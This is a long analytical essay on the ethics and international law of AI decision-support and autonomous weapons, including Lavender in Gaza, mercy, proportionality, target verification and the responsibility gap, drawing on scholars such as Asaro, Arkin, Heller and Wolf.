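The right-reasons argument leads to an odd conclusion about landmines. Purves and his colleagues consider a mine that can tell soldiers from civilians. They accept that it would be a moral improvement on an ordinary mine, but hold that it also faces an objection that the ordinary mine doesn't, because only the improved mine chooses whom to kill. Yet everyone the improved mine kills would also have died if they had stepped on the ordinary one. The sensor only spares people, so it is hard to see how adding it wrongs the soldiers who are still killed.

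The racist soldier may also be a misleading example. Whatever we think about motives, we have good reason to keep him out of the army, because he will probably commit a crime when nobody is watching. Even if we imagine that he never will, our distrust may persist out of habit. His motives make him a worse person, but it doesn't follow that the lawful targets he shoots suffer a greater wrong than those his comrades shoot.

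### Mercy

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but it doesn't require them to kill every one they can. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once had a clear shot at a man running along a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He didn't fire, because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature rather than a fascist. The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses such episodes as "naked soldier" cases.

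One argument for keeping the decision with humans is that people sometimes see a good reason to spare someone they may lawfully kill. A system built to identify lawful targets does not account for such reasons, so replacing people with it removes a chance of survival that targets used to have. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* makes the point about compassion, arguing that relying on AI obscures the good that people can do even in war.

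Mercy explains better than dignity why the victim should care who decides. The officer in the first strike could have spared him, even though she didn't. Over many strikes, the chance of mercy would change how many people die. If officers spared one lawful target in a hundred (an invented figure), ten people would survive out of every 1,000 whom a machine would have killed.

Programmers could respond by writing generous rules, such as never firing on anyone who is bathing, asleep or carrying a wounded person. A machine would apply these rules more consistently than a frightened soldier. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, answer that nobody can train a system on every factor that might be relevant to a decision to kill, and that people can notice something important even when they aren't looking for it. No programmer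 would have thought to write a rule about the trousers. But a crude rule that always works may still spare more people than human judgement that only sometimes notices such details, and nobody has the figures to compare them.

Human mercy is also uneven. A soldier may spare a man who looks like his brother and shoot one who doesn't. Mercy fails easily when someone else can do the same job. In the First World War, the writer Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to a sergeant, who shot the German.

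A person can feel mercy only after learning something that might prompt it. Orwell saw an enemy soldier holding up his trousers as he ran, but the Israeli officers who checked only that a target was male learned almost nothing about him as a person. An officer who decides on that basis shows little more mercy than a program would. The argument from mercy supports letting officers see the people they may kill at least as much as it supports keeping an officer in the process.

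### People as entries in a category

Renic and Schwarz point out that defenders of autonomous weapons usually worry about hot-blooded crimes, such as a massacre by enraged troops, whereas some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly. They call this systematic killing. Its organisers sort people into a category, treat everyone in it alike, and divide the work so that nobody feels responsible for the whole.

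Renic and Schwarz's examples include the Second Boer War, in which British forces swept the countryside in organised drives and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave troops a reason to count almost any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy. A more recent example is the American drone programme. An intelligence source said that the people the programme hunted were "just a 'selector' to an analyst" and that analysts eventually stopped using a target's real name. Renic and Schwarz say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide. They are looking for features that recur in milder forms.

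In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Kelman described three processes that lead ordinary people to take part in killing. In his account, authorisation lets people hand their moral responsibility to someone above them. Routinisation breaks killing into small technical tasks, which leaves fewer moments when anyone would ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation excludes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought it also damages the perpetrators, who stop acting on their own values.

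Renic and Schwarz argue that AI strengthens deference to authority, division of labour and dehumanisation. Operators defer to a machine that seems neutral and superior, much as they would to a commanding officer. Software splits the work between designers, data scientists, commanders and operators. It also has to represent people as data before it can classify them, so it turns them into objects by design.

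In this argument, the second strike, judged alone, need not be any worse than the first. The danger is that a practice of many such strikes gradually makes the people who run it less likely to notice or care when it goes wrong. The reported events in Gaza fit this prediction fairly well, particularly the case of the officer who only later saw adding 1,200 people to a tracking program as a serious decision. But they don't show that software was the cause, because the army was also at war after a massacre and had already loosened its rules.

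The historical examples support both sides of the argument. People did all the sorting and killing in South Africa and Vietnam without AI, so human involvement offered the victims little protection. The body count was harmful because commanders rewarded high numbers, and a quota would have the same effect on officers who studied every file by hand. Renic and Schwarz also acknowledge that the dehumanisation in the drone programme was mainly at the level of policy. They note that many drone crews described their work as intimate and psychologically exhausting, so distance and screens evidently don't numb everyone.

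Some defenders of autonomous weapons count relief from that exhaustion as a benefit. Massimiliano Cappuccio and two colleagues argue that the weapons could spare soldiers moral injury, the lasting distress of having violated one's own conscience. Sparing them is a benefit, but if the distress also makes people stop, complain or report a crime, removing it would make those responses less likely.

The law of war also sorts people into categories. Replying to his critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) says that the law has a "machine logic" of its own. A person is a combatant or a civilian, is fighting or surrendering, and soldiers can usually tell which from visible behaviour. He thinks soldiers can follow these rules because they don't have to read anyone's mind. He is right that categories protect people, since the law protects a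 soldier who raises his hands however much the enemy hates him. But his examples are uniforms, white flags and tanks, whereas Lavender reportedly categorised people by their phone habits and social contacts, which a target can't change by raising his hands.

### The case for machines that would kill fewer civilians

The best-known argument on the other side comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2010 article on ethical autonomy in unmanned systems. He argues that human soldiers often break the law of war. A machine would feel no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and with no need to protect itself, it could hold its fire until the target was certain. Engineers could add what Arkin calls an ethical governor, a program that blocks any attack that the law or the rules of engagement forbid. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, in Dakota Digital Review, explains that the machine would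 only have to be better than the average soldier, not perfect.

Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mostly from a 2006 mental health survey of American troops in Iraq, which Schieman also describes in the philosophy journal *Existenz*. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant or damaged property.

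However, the survey doesn't show how machines would behave. Soldiers kill civilians by mistake as well as out of cruelty, and a machine without emotions can still mistake a civilian for a fighter. According to research by Larry Lewis that Renic and Schwarz cite, close to half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification.

Arkin's argument is most convincing where soldiers make errors because they are in danger. At a checkpoint, a frightened guard may shoot the driver of a car that doesn't slow down, whereas a robot could wait to see whether the driver has a bomb. The argument is weaker for planned strikes on people at home. The crews who bombed houses in Gaza faced little danger from the people inside. Anger could still affect such strikes through the rules. If an angry commander lowers the threshold or raises the permitted number of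 civilian deaths, a machine that feels no anger will still apply those rules to everyone they cover.

Heller broadens the argument by adding the many biases that psychologists have found in human decisions. He also makes it more cautious by permitting an autonomous weapon only in situations where it complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers do, and by requiring the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks autonomous weapons could meet this standard soon for combat in the air and at sea, but says that for close fighting in dense cities it may take decades or never happen.

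Schwarz and Renic (2025) question Heller's evidence in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, tracing two of his accuracy figures, both around 95%, to company material. One came from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls. Heller accepted that companies tend to exaggerate what they sell, but he denied that this defeats his argument. He argued that soldiers also make errors and are harder than machines to train under realistic conditions, because an exercise cannot give a recruit a genuine fear of death.

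Suppose Arkin and Heller are right about some type of mission. In an invented example, 1,000 strikes would kill 100 civilians if officers made the decisions and 60 if machines did. Insisting on human decisions would then mean 40 more civilian deaths. Heller thinks rejecting the machines in such a case is ethically problematic, and asks whether it matters to a dead civilian what kind of error killed them.

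This is a strong reply to anyone who treats dignity as absolute. The 40 civilians also have dignity, and if we asked everyone in the area beforehand, most would probably choose the lower risk. Purves and his colleagues can agree, because they allow that lives may outweigh their objection. But Asaro says that when a state determines someone's rights, no level of performance would make an automated system an acceptable replacement for a person. To hold that view about the 1,000 strikes, he has to accept that having a human decide was worth the deaths of the 40 civilians.

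Who bears the risk of death matters as well as how many people die. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) defend autonomous weapons, and for them the crucial question is whether the weapons redistribute risk fairly. If an army replaced its infantry with robots, saving 50 of its own soldiers but killing 10 more civilians, total deaths would fall by 40, but the army would have shifted risk from soldiers to civilians. Simpson and Müller think some autonomous weapons will redistribute risk fairly.

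Even if the moral reasoning is sound, it doesn't show what machines can do now. No published data on actual strikes, including the figures from Somalia, show that replacing human decisions with software has reduced civilian deaths. Some defenders therefore make only a modest claim. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, argues against banning the weapons without claiming that armies ought, all things considered, to use them. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, responds to the claim that a ban would be morally counterproductive. The group wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control and any that would target people directly. The second prohibition would still allow weapons that attack missiles or vehicles, for which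 Heller's optimism is more plausible.

### Artillery and landmines

If it is wrong to kill people whom nobody has considered individually, armies have been doing wrong for centuries. The table compares five kinds of attack. Its last row describes the process that Israeli officers said was used to target junior men early in the war in Gaza.

| Attack | Did someone decide to attack then and there? | Did someone consider this individual? | Could someone spare this individual? |
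|---|---|---|---|
| Sniper's shot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artillery fire on a trench | Yes | No | Only by sparing everyone in it |
| Anti-personnel landmine | No | No | No |
| Autonomous weapon that attacks anyone who fits a description | No | No | Only if someone is supervising it |
| Strike on a man marked by Lavender | Yes | Barely | Yes, but with little information that might prompt it |

Artillery kills people whom no one has considered individually, yet few of those who object to autonomous weapons want to ban it. They could avoid the inconsistency by asking only that a human decide on each use of force, which is roughly Asaro's position. A commander who decides to shell a trench knows that there are soldiers in it and what shells do to them. However, a commander who sends out a single autonomous weapon for an hour, over a battlefield with no civilians, knows almost as much.

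Landmines fail every test in the table, and Asaro calls them precursors of autonomous weapons. More than 150 states have banned anti-personnel mines, mainly because the mines go on killing and maiming civilians for decades. The ban therefore doesn't show that people reject killing without a human decision.

Heller's example of the CAPTOR, an American naval mine, is harder for the critics to answer. The mine waited on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. It could have killed a whole crew without anyone deciding to attack at that moment, yet it attracted little moral outrage. Schwarz and Renic answer that the weapons they fear use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics, and with much more autonomy. That is a good reason to expect more mistakes, but it doesn't explain why a human decision should matter when the weapon makes no mistakes.

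Heller also mentions reconnaissance by fire, in which troops shoot at a place where the enemy might be hiding to see whether anyone shoots back, without knowing whom they may hit. Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who does this still understands what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may understand that equally well.

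A better distinction is between attacking a place or a force and singling out a person. Artillery crews who shell a trench make no claim about any particular soldier in it, except that he is there with the enemy. An army that bombs a man's home because software has marked him as a fighter is acting on a claim about him. The claim may be false, and he may be the only person who could easily disprove it. If nobody able to examine the claim has done so, he has a complaint that the soldier in the trench doesn't have. Asaro's comparison with a court fits this case best, because courts exist to examine accusations.

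On this view, the duty to consider someone individually grows stronger as an attack becomes more personal. Long-range artillery could be acceptable without such consideration, while a more precise strike on a named person would require a human to examine the evidence, even though it might well kill fewer bystanders. The view gives no reason to object to the second strike in the original example if someone had already checked that the evidence about the man was true. It also can't justify an unlimited number of additional deaths.

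### What people in nine countries believe

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of public attitudes that the polling company Ipsos conducted in January 2026. It covered 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as recommending evacuation routes. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

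The system without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). Identifying targets for air strikes was the most popular of the three lethal uses. Most people apparently don't reject military AI outright, though they are warier of it when it kills without human involvement.

The researchers also asked whether respondents objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. These objections were almost unrelated to support for the six uses taken together. For the fully autonomous system, the association was about eight times as strong, but still only about a quarter as strong as the association with believing that AI benefits society. People with more hawkish views on military force were more supportive overall. Unexpectedly, people who saw AI as more dangerous were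 also more supportive overall, perhaps because they feared what rival states would do with it.

The wording of the questions limits what we can conclude from the answers. The autonomous system was defensive and attacked "enemy units" on a battlefield, which is very different from bombing a man at home with his family. The question about air strikes gave no detail on how carefully anyone would check the targets, and many respondents may have assumed that an officer would examine each one. The survey also left out Israel, Ukraine and Russia.

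A majority can be wrong about ethics, so none of this shows whether the second strike is worse than the first. It is slightly more relevant to Sparrow's argument, because he thinks respect depends partly on convention. If people widely regarded killing by machine as degrading, armies would have some reason to avoid it. The ratings suggest an unease about autonomous killing that is far weaker than the general revulsion people feel at the mutilation of corpses.

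### When a person approves the machine's choice

In a third hypothetical strike, software selects the man, and an officer approves the attack after 20 seconds without looking at the evidence. Armed forces could call this a human decision. Whether it answers each moral objection depends on what that objection requires.

In 2012, Asaro wrote that a person who watches a list of targets stream across a screen, and has to press a button to authorise each attack, "may be no better than an automaton". He says decision-makers need enough time, training and information, and must be accountable for what they decide. He also warns against lowering the standard to match what people can do under pressure. Designers who create conditions in which nobody can judge well can't defend their machine by showing that it does as well as people in those conditions. Schwarz and Renic describe American operators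 of Maven authorising as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

The officer in the third strike also has trouble acting for the right reasons. She can say that the software is usually correct, and trusting a reliable source is often reasonable, as when a commander relies on an analyst's summary. But the analyst knows what the suspect did, so someone in the chain of command knows the reason that justifies killing him. When a man's score comes from patterns that nobody has examined, there may be no one who knows why he in particular is a target. The officer's approval doesn't change that, and more approvals like hers wouldn't either.

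She could still show mercy by pressing the other button, but she has seen nothing that might move her to do so. The worry about systematic killing applies in full, because Kelman was describing people who carry out routine tasks under someone else's authority. The humanitarian argument doesn't favour the third strike over the second either. An approval that changes nothing leaves the software's error rate the same, so the third strike is no safer.

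Wood and Rebera are more hopeful about people who work with opaque systems, whose users can't see how an input leads to an output. They argue that experienced people can learn to judge such a system from outside, as an animal handler learns to read an animal. In their example, software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat, and a person reviewing the video sees that he has no weapon. She can catch the error without understanding why the software made it, but she needs the video, which is independent evidence of the kind that the officer in the third strike lacks.

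Some writers treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. They argue that a commander should avoid opaque systems by default. She should delegate tasks to one only if she expects to run out of judgement otherwise, and only after trying simpler software or other people. If she has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day, she has delegated too much.

This advice is sensible when the enemy sets the pace, as in Wood and Rebera's main example of a commander who faces a growing attack and may need software to intercept incoming missiles. It works less well when an army sets its own pace. Commanders who want 1,000 new targets a day will always be short of human judgement, and the principle could seem to justify the software that helped to create the shortage. The army that bombed junior fighters in their homes could have preserved its officers' judgement by attacking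 fewer people.

Learning to read a system also takes time and feedback. A dog handler soon learns when she has misread a dog, but a targeting officer may never hear of her mistakes. Wood and Rebera themselves note that developers may retrain a system within months or weeks. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models could leave officers supervising a system that is new to them.

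## What the law asks of the person who decides, and who answers for mistakes

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out in most detail the duties that the law of war places on whoever plans or approves an attack. That person must verify that the target is lawful, treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian, and weigh the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage.

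By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it. On these points, therefore, only customary law binds Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran. Customary law consists of the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to.

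Much of the treaty restates customary law, which narrows the difference. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that Israel and the United States both accept the treaty's definition of a military objective. The duty to verify targets is probably customary law too. The rule about doubt is less settled. Until July 2023, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual denied that customary law included a presumption of protection in cases of doubt. Under a revision that month, commanders are to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

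### Verifying a target that software has proposed

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, applies this duty to a system like Lavender. An army first decides which class of people it may lawfully attack. It then chooses a method and a set of features for recognising them, classifies each person, and finds the people it has classified as targets. Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage, because carelessness at one stage can undo careful work at another. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after mistaking it for a different building, an error that careful assessment of the intended building could not have prevented.

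List approval can satisfy the duty at the first stage. Armed forces commonly declare all active members of an enemy group to be lawful targets, and nobody needs to repeat that legal reasoning for each member. But a decision that Hamas fighters are lawful targets doesn't establish that a particular man is a fighter, or that he is the man now entering the house. Police officers and rescue workers are generally civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, so an army that counts them all as fighters has made a legal mistake at the first stage that better software can't correct.

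A score can be part of verification. Wolf distinguishes the facts that make someone a lawful target from features that tend to accompany those facts. Even a uniform is only such a feature, since soldiers are lawful targets for belonging to the enemy's forces. Several weak indicators together might be strong enough, but the army has to know how often the combination is wrong. Wolf lists measuring that error rate as the first precaution in choosing features.

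"Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On Wolf's reading, an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. Suppose a change to the software would halve the number of people it wrongly marks. For every 1,000 people marked, the change would spare 100 if the error rate is 20%, but only five if it is 1%. The law can therefore require an army to do more to improve an inaccurate system than an accurate one.

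The length of the list matters too, because halving the error rate spares far more people on a list of 37,000 than on a list of 50. Checking every name on the longer list also takes far more work, which an army could fairly give as a reason for not doing individual checks. But the work hardly depends on the length of the list for measures an army takes only once, such as correcting the training data or testing a few hundred names after lowering the threshold, so it would struggle to show that these weren't feasible.

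Wolf treats the reported check that a target was male as a possible precaution, because it added information the software had not used. The check could catch few errors, though, and the treaty requires everything feasible.

Someone else may have failed in this duty more than the officer who made that check. A speaker at a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) said that the duty to take precautions falls on people with both the authority and the practical ability to take them. An officer with 20 seconds per target has the authority to reject a name but little ability to investigate it, so much of the duty falls on whoever set his instructions and workload.

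### How much doubt protects a person

Article 50 says that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't set a percentage for how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt were enough, armies could almost never attack fighters who don't wear uniforms. Military lawyers therefore usually ask whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe that the person was a lawful target. A United Nations tribunal used a similar test in 2003 when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo.

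In the invented example of 600,000 men, 17% of those on the strict list were civilians. Lawyers could disagree about whether an officer could reasonably attack a man knowing only that he was on it. They should agree that it would be unreasonable to attack the men added by the looser threshold on that basis, since only 12% of them were fighters.

The rule about doubt protects each person separately, so the relevant figure is the system's precision among people with similar scores. The overall average includes much stronger cases, so it can't remove the doubt about a weak one.

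### Why a preset number cannot settle proportionality

For proportionality, only a "concrete and direct" military advantage counts. Killing a junior fighter who is about to launch a rocket may bring a large advantage, while killing another who guards an empty tunnel brings very little. Allowing 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior fighter ignores this difference. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, accepts that 15 deaths could sometimes be proportionate, but she says "you can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets" (quoted in Scharf and Bazzy, 2026, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*).

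A preset limit on expected civilian casualties can be lawful if officers still assess each strike that falls below it. The American version, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, was meant to determine who had to approve a strike, not whether it was legal. The United States introduced these values in 2011 and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018, according to *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (Dorsey, 2026).

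More importantly, Dorsey argues that proportionality is a final safeguard, relevant only after the attacker has taken all feasible steps to avoid harming civilians. Suppose that bombing a man at home tonight would kill ten of his relatives, while bombing him on the road tomorrow would kill nobody else. If waiting is feasible, the attacker must wait, even if ten deaths would not be excessive.

This is a serious problem for the reported practice of alerting officers when a man came home. Wolf observes that the choice of location appeared to maximise the harm to others rather than reduce it. The Israeli officers said homes were easier to find than other places, so the army could argue that it had no feasible alternative. But it would have to show this for the strikes in question, and since the rule applied to thousands of men, it is unlikely that anyone looked for an alternative each time.

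### How numbers can displace judgement

Dorsey and Bo reject the assumption that having a person make the final decision makes decision-support systems fairly harmless. They argue that speed, software errors and cognitive biases are more dangerous in combination. In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Dorsey adds that people often treat the software's errors as non-critical because they presume human oversight will correct them. If developers tolerate errors because they expect reviewers to catch them, and reviewers check less carefully because they trust the developers' testing, each group relies on work the other hasn't done.

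In her 2026 article, Dorsey places these systems in a much longer history. During the Vietnam War, the American military's Hamlet Evaluation System rated villages by measures such as enemy presence and government control. The ratings looked objective but rested on subjective reports that officials sometimes manipulated. Later programs, one of them nicknamed "Bugsplat", estimated how many civilians a strike would harm. Dorsey thinks such tools draw attention to what is easy to count. An estimate of immediate deaths may leave out a secondary explosion, or the people who fall ill after a strike destroys their water supply.

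She also fears anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgements. If a program predicts 12 civilian deaths and the limit is 20, an officer may see that the strike is eight deaths under the limit and not ask whether the target is worth 12 lives, or whether a smaller bomb would spare most of them.

Anchoring is well established in other fields, but Dorsey's article is a legal and historical argument and doesn't measure how much these numbers change commanders' decisions. Numbers can also restrain people. When the Israeli limit fell to five, "B." found that he often couldn't attack. A commander also needs some estimate of the deaths to judge whether they would be excessive, and written estimates let investigators compare what the commander expected with what happened, a comparison Dorsey herself wants armed forces to make. Her argument is much more persuasive against using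 a number as the decision than against using it as evidence.

### Whether the law requires a person to deliberate

Some lawyers think this criticism sets a higher standard than the law does. Attackers' legal responsibility depends on what they reasonably believed at the time, even if they were wrong. In 1948, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. On this view, a commander who reasonably relies on good software has obeyed the law even if the software makes a mistake.

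Schmitt goes further and argues that the Gospel and Lavender can help an army obey the law by bringing up a report that an analyst would have missed or replacing old information with new. He thinks failing to use them could sometimes breach the duty to take precautions. He also considers criticism of the 20-second checks too narrow, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process.

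Schmitt's legal point is sound, but he has no first-hand knowledge of how the army used the systems, and he relies partly on the IDF's disputed description of Lavender as a mere database. JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, also describes later corroboration and legal review, citing the IDF's rules. Twenty seconds at one stage might be enough if those steps took place, but Schmitt's argument doesn't defend the strikes if they didn't. He calls reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling".

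Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require human judgement to carry it out, so a future weapon might do it as well as a person or better. He points out that states disagree about whether the law requires human involvement in selecting targets. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks must make these judgements themselves. An article in JUSTICE reaches a similar conclusion by interpreting the "reasonable military commander" standard as referring to a human commander.

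The treaty's wording partly supports each side. It places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. But people can use a machine to help them perform a duty, and Jensen is probably right that the treaty contains no explicit rule requiring someone to think about every target separately.

This matters a great deal for autonomous weapons but much less for the strikes in Gaza. Even if the law requires only reasonable conduct, somebody must have done everything feasible to verify the target. Approval from a person or a program can't make up for inadequate verification if it adds no information.

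### Following one mistake through the chain

Suppose an army kills a rescue worker in his home after software wrongly marked him as a fighter. At least four people contributed to his death.

| Person | Contribution | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Labelled some rescue workers as fighters in the training data | "I never chose a target" |
| Analyst | Lowered the threshold, which put him on the list | "My superiors wanted more names" |
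| Approver | Checked only that he was male | "My orders were to trust the list" |
| Commander | Approved the use of the list and the civilian-death allowance | "Tests showed that the list was 90% accurate" |

A breach of the law of war is not always a crime. To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor usually has to prove intent. In 2015, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building held by the Taliban and attacked it, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people but charged nobody with a crime, explaining that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

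The approver in the example also meant to kill a fighter. Scharf and Bazzy say the issue is then whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. Under the International Criminal Court's more lenient statute, even an unreasonable mistake can be a defence if the person lacked the required knowledge. The tribunal that tried Galić was stricter and held that recklessness could be enough. The same 20-second approval might therefore be a crime before one court and not before another.

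The commander's position is different because he approved a whole list. If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a list of 20 has a 12% chance of containing no mistakes, and a list of 100 has a chance of less than one in 30,000. The commander therefore knows that some of the men on the list are almost certainly not fighters, even though the approver can honestly believe that each man probably is.

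A prosecutor could argue that the commander therefore knew his forces would attack civilians. The defence would answer that every general who orders thousands of strikes knows some will be mistakes, and that treating this knowledge as intent would turn every large air campaign into a crime. Knowing the error rate probably isn't enough by itself to prove intent. But a commander who knew the rate and refused an easy way to reduce it can't plausibly call the deaths unforeseeable.

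### Command responsibility

Commanders can also be guilty of crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, they are liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known about the subordinates' crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so the doctrine looks like a promising way to deal with careless use of AI.

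Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". A commander's duty to train troops would become a duty to test the system, and the duty to stop troops' crimes would become a duty to monitor and override the system. Discipline would apply to the people responsible for the system, since nobody can punish software. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because each controls part of how the system works.

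Command responsibility makes one person answer for another's crime, but software can't commit a crime because it has no intent. If the approver made an honest mistake, he may not have committed one either, in which case there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Judges would have to change the doctrine considerably to accept the proposal, but criminal courts are supposed to interpret crimes narrowly. The word "commander" is also a stretch for a developer who can't stop an attack and may have left the project years earlier.

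Scharf and Bazzy also acknowledge that a commander may be unable to foresee an opaque system's errors. They reject strict liability, which would punish people regardless of fault. As a second route, they suggest holding people liable as accessories if they knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. This fits the commander in the example better because it concerns what he did himself.

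Sometimes using AI hardly affects who is responsible. In late 2023, Israel used an experimental audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. People in the military warned that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. The strike went ahead, killing Biari and more than 125 civilians. If the account is right, whoever approved the strike had a warning about the main danger, and software can't be blamed for the decision to accept it. Responsibility therefore seems clear in this case, although Scharf and Bazzy say it shows how AI complicates accountability.

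### The responsibility gap and the nearest operator

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the problem of who is responsible for a machine that learns. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. If the machine changes its behaviour by learning, its maker and user may be unable to do so, and blaming them for the result seems unfair.

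Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander and the machine. The programmer can't foresee every choice made by a system designed to choose for itself, and the commander doesn't control those choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. He held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

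A common reply is that commanders are responsible for choosing the system and for trusting it. Someone who releases a dangerous dog in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even if they couldn't predict which child. This reply works well for Lavender, because the army had tested a sample and knew the system would wrongly mark many people, though nobody could have predicted each one. The reply is weaker if a system passes careful tests and then fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect. Then there may be no one to blame, as with some accidents that don't involve AI.

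The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has almost the opposite worry. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the nearest operator may take the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

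The driver had reportedly been watching a video on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. The approver in the example may not be one either, because he could have refused to approve names he had no time to check. But blaming only him would leave the training data, the threshold and the instructions unchanged, and the next approver would make the same mistakes.

Military practice suggests a third outcome, in which investigators identify many errors and punish no one. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom the military had mistaken for a threat. The Pentagon admitted the mistake and disciplined nobody. Wrongful deaths therefore went unpunished before Lavender, but AI can make it even harder to hold someone responsible by adding more contributors to the decision and making their reasons harder to trace.

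### What the state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when, as Schmitt notes, they exceed their authority. Its responsibility doesn't depend on any individual's guilt, so if the United States failed to take feasible precautions before striking the school in Minab, it breached the law whether or not any officer committed a crime. A state that breaches the law must usually stop the breach and make reparation.

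That duty is hard to enforce, because international courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and national courts often refuse to hear claims against foreign governments. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the disaster, without a judgment on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families but did not admit legal liability.

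State responsibility can give a government a reason to fix the whole system, which putting one person on trial for approving a strike doesn't. But taxpayers bear the cost, and a commander who expects the state to pay may be no more careful.

### Orders that people must refuse

Soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and following one is no defence. The best-known Israeli statement of this rule came after border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab citizens of Israel at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The victims were returning from work and didn't know a curfew had begun. The court said a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it. It convicted eight of the men, but all were free within a few years, and the brigade commander later received a token fine.

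The duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders is a weak safeguard against mistakes hidden in the data. A soldier ordered to shoot villagers on their way home can see that the order is wrong. But when the order is to bomb a house because a man on a list has entered it, the pilot sees coordinates and the approver sees a name. Neither has the information that would make the order manifestly unlawful, even if the man is a rescue worker. The duty is more useful when the order's terms are themselves unlawful, as in an instruction to kill everyone in a district.

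People must also feel that the decision is partly theirs. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) tested how orders affect this feeling. Participants took turns pressing keys that could take money from another participant or give her a painful electric shock, either by choice or on an experimenter's orders. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and they estimated the delay. People tend to perceive a shorter delay when they feel they caused the result, so researchers use the estimates as an indirect measure of the sense of agency.

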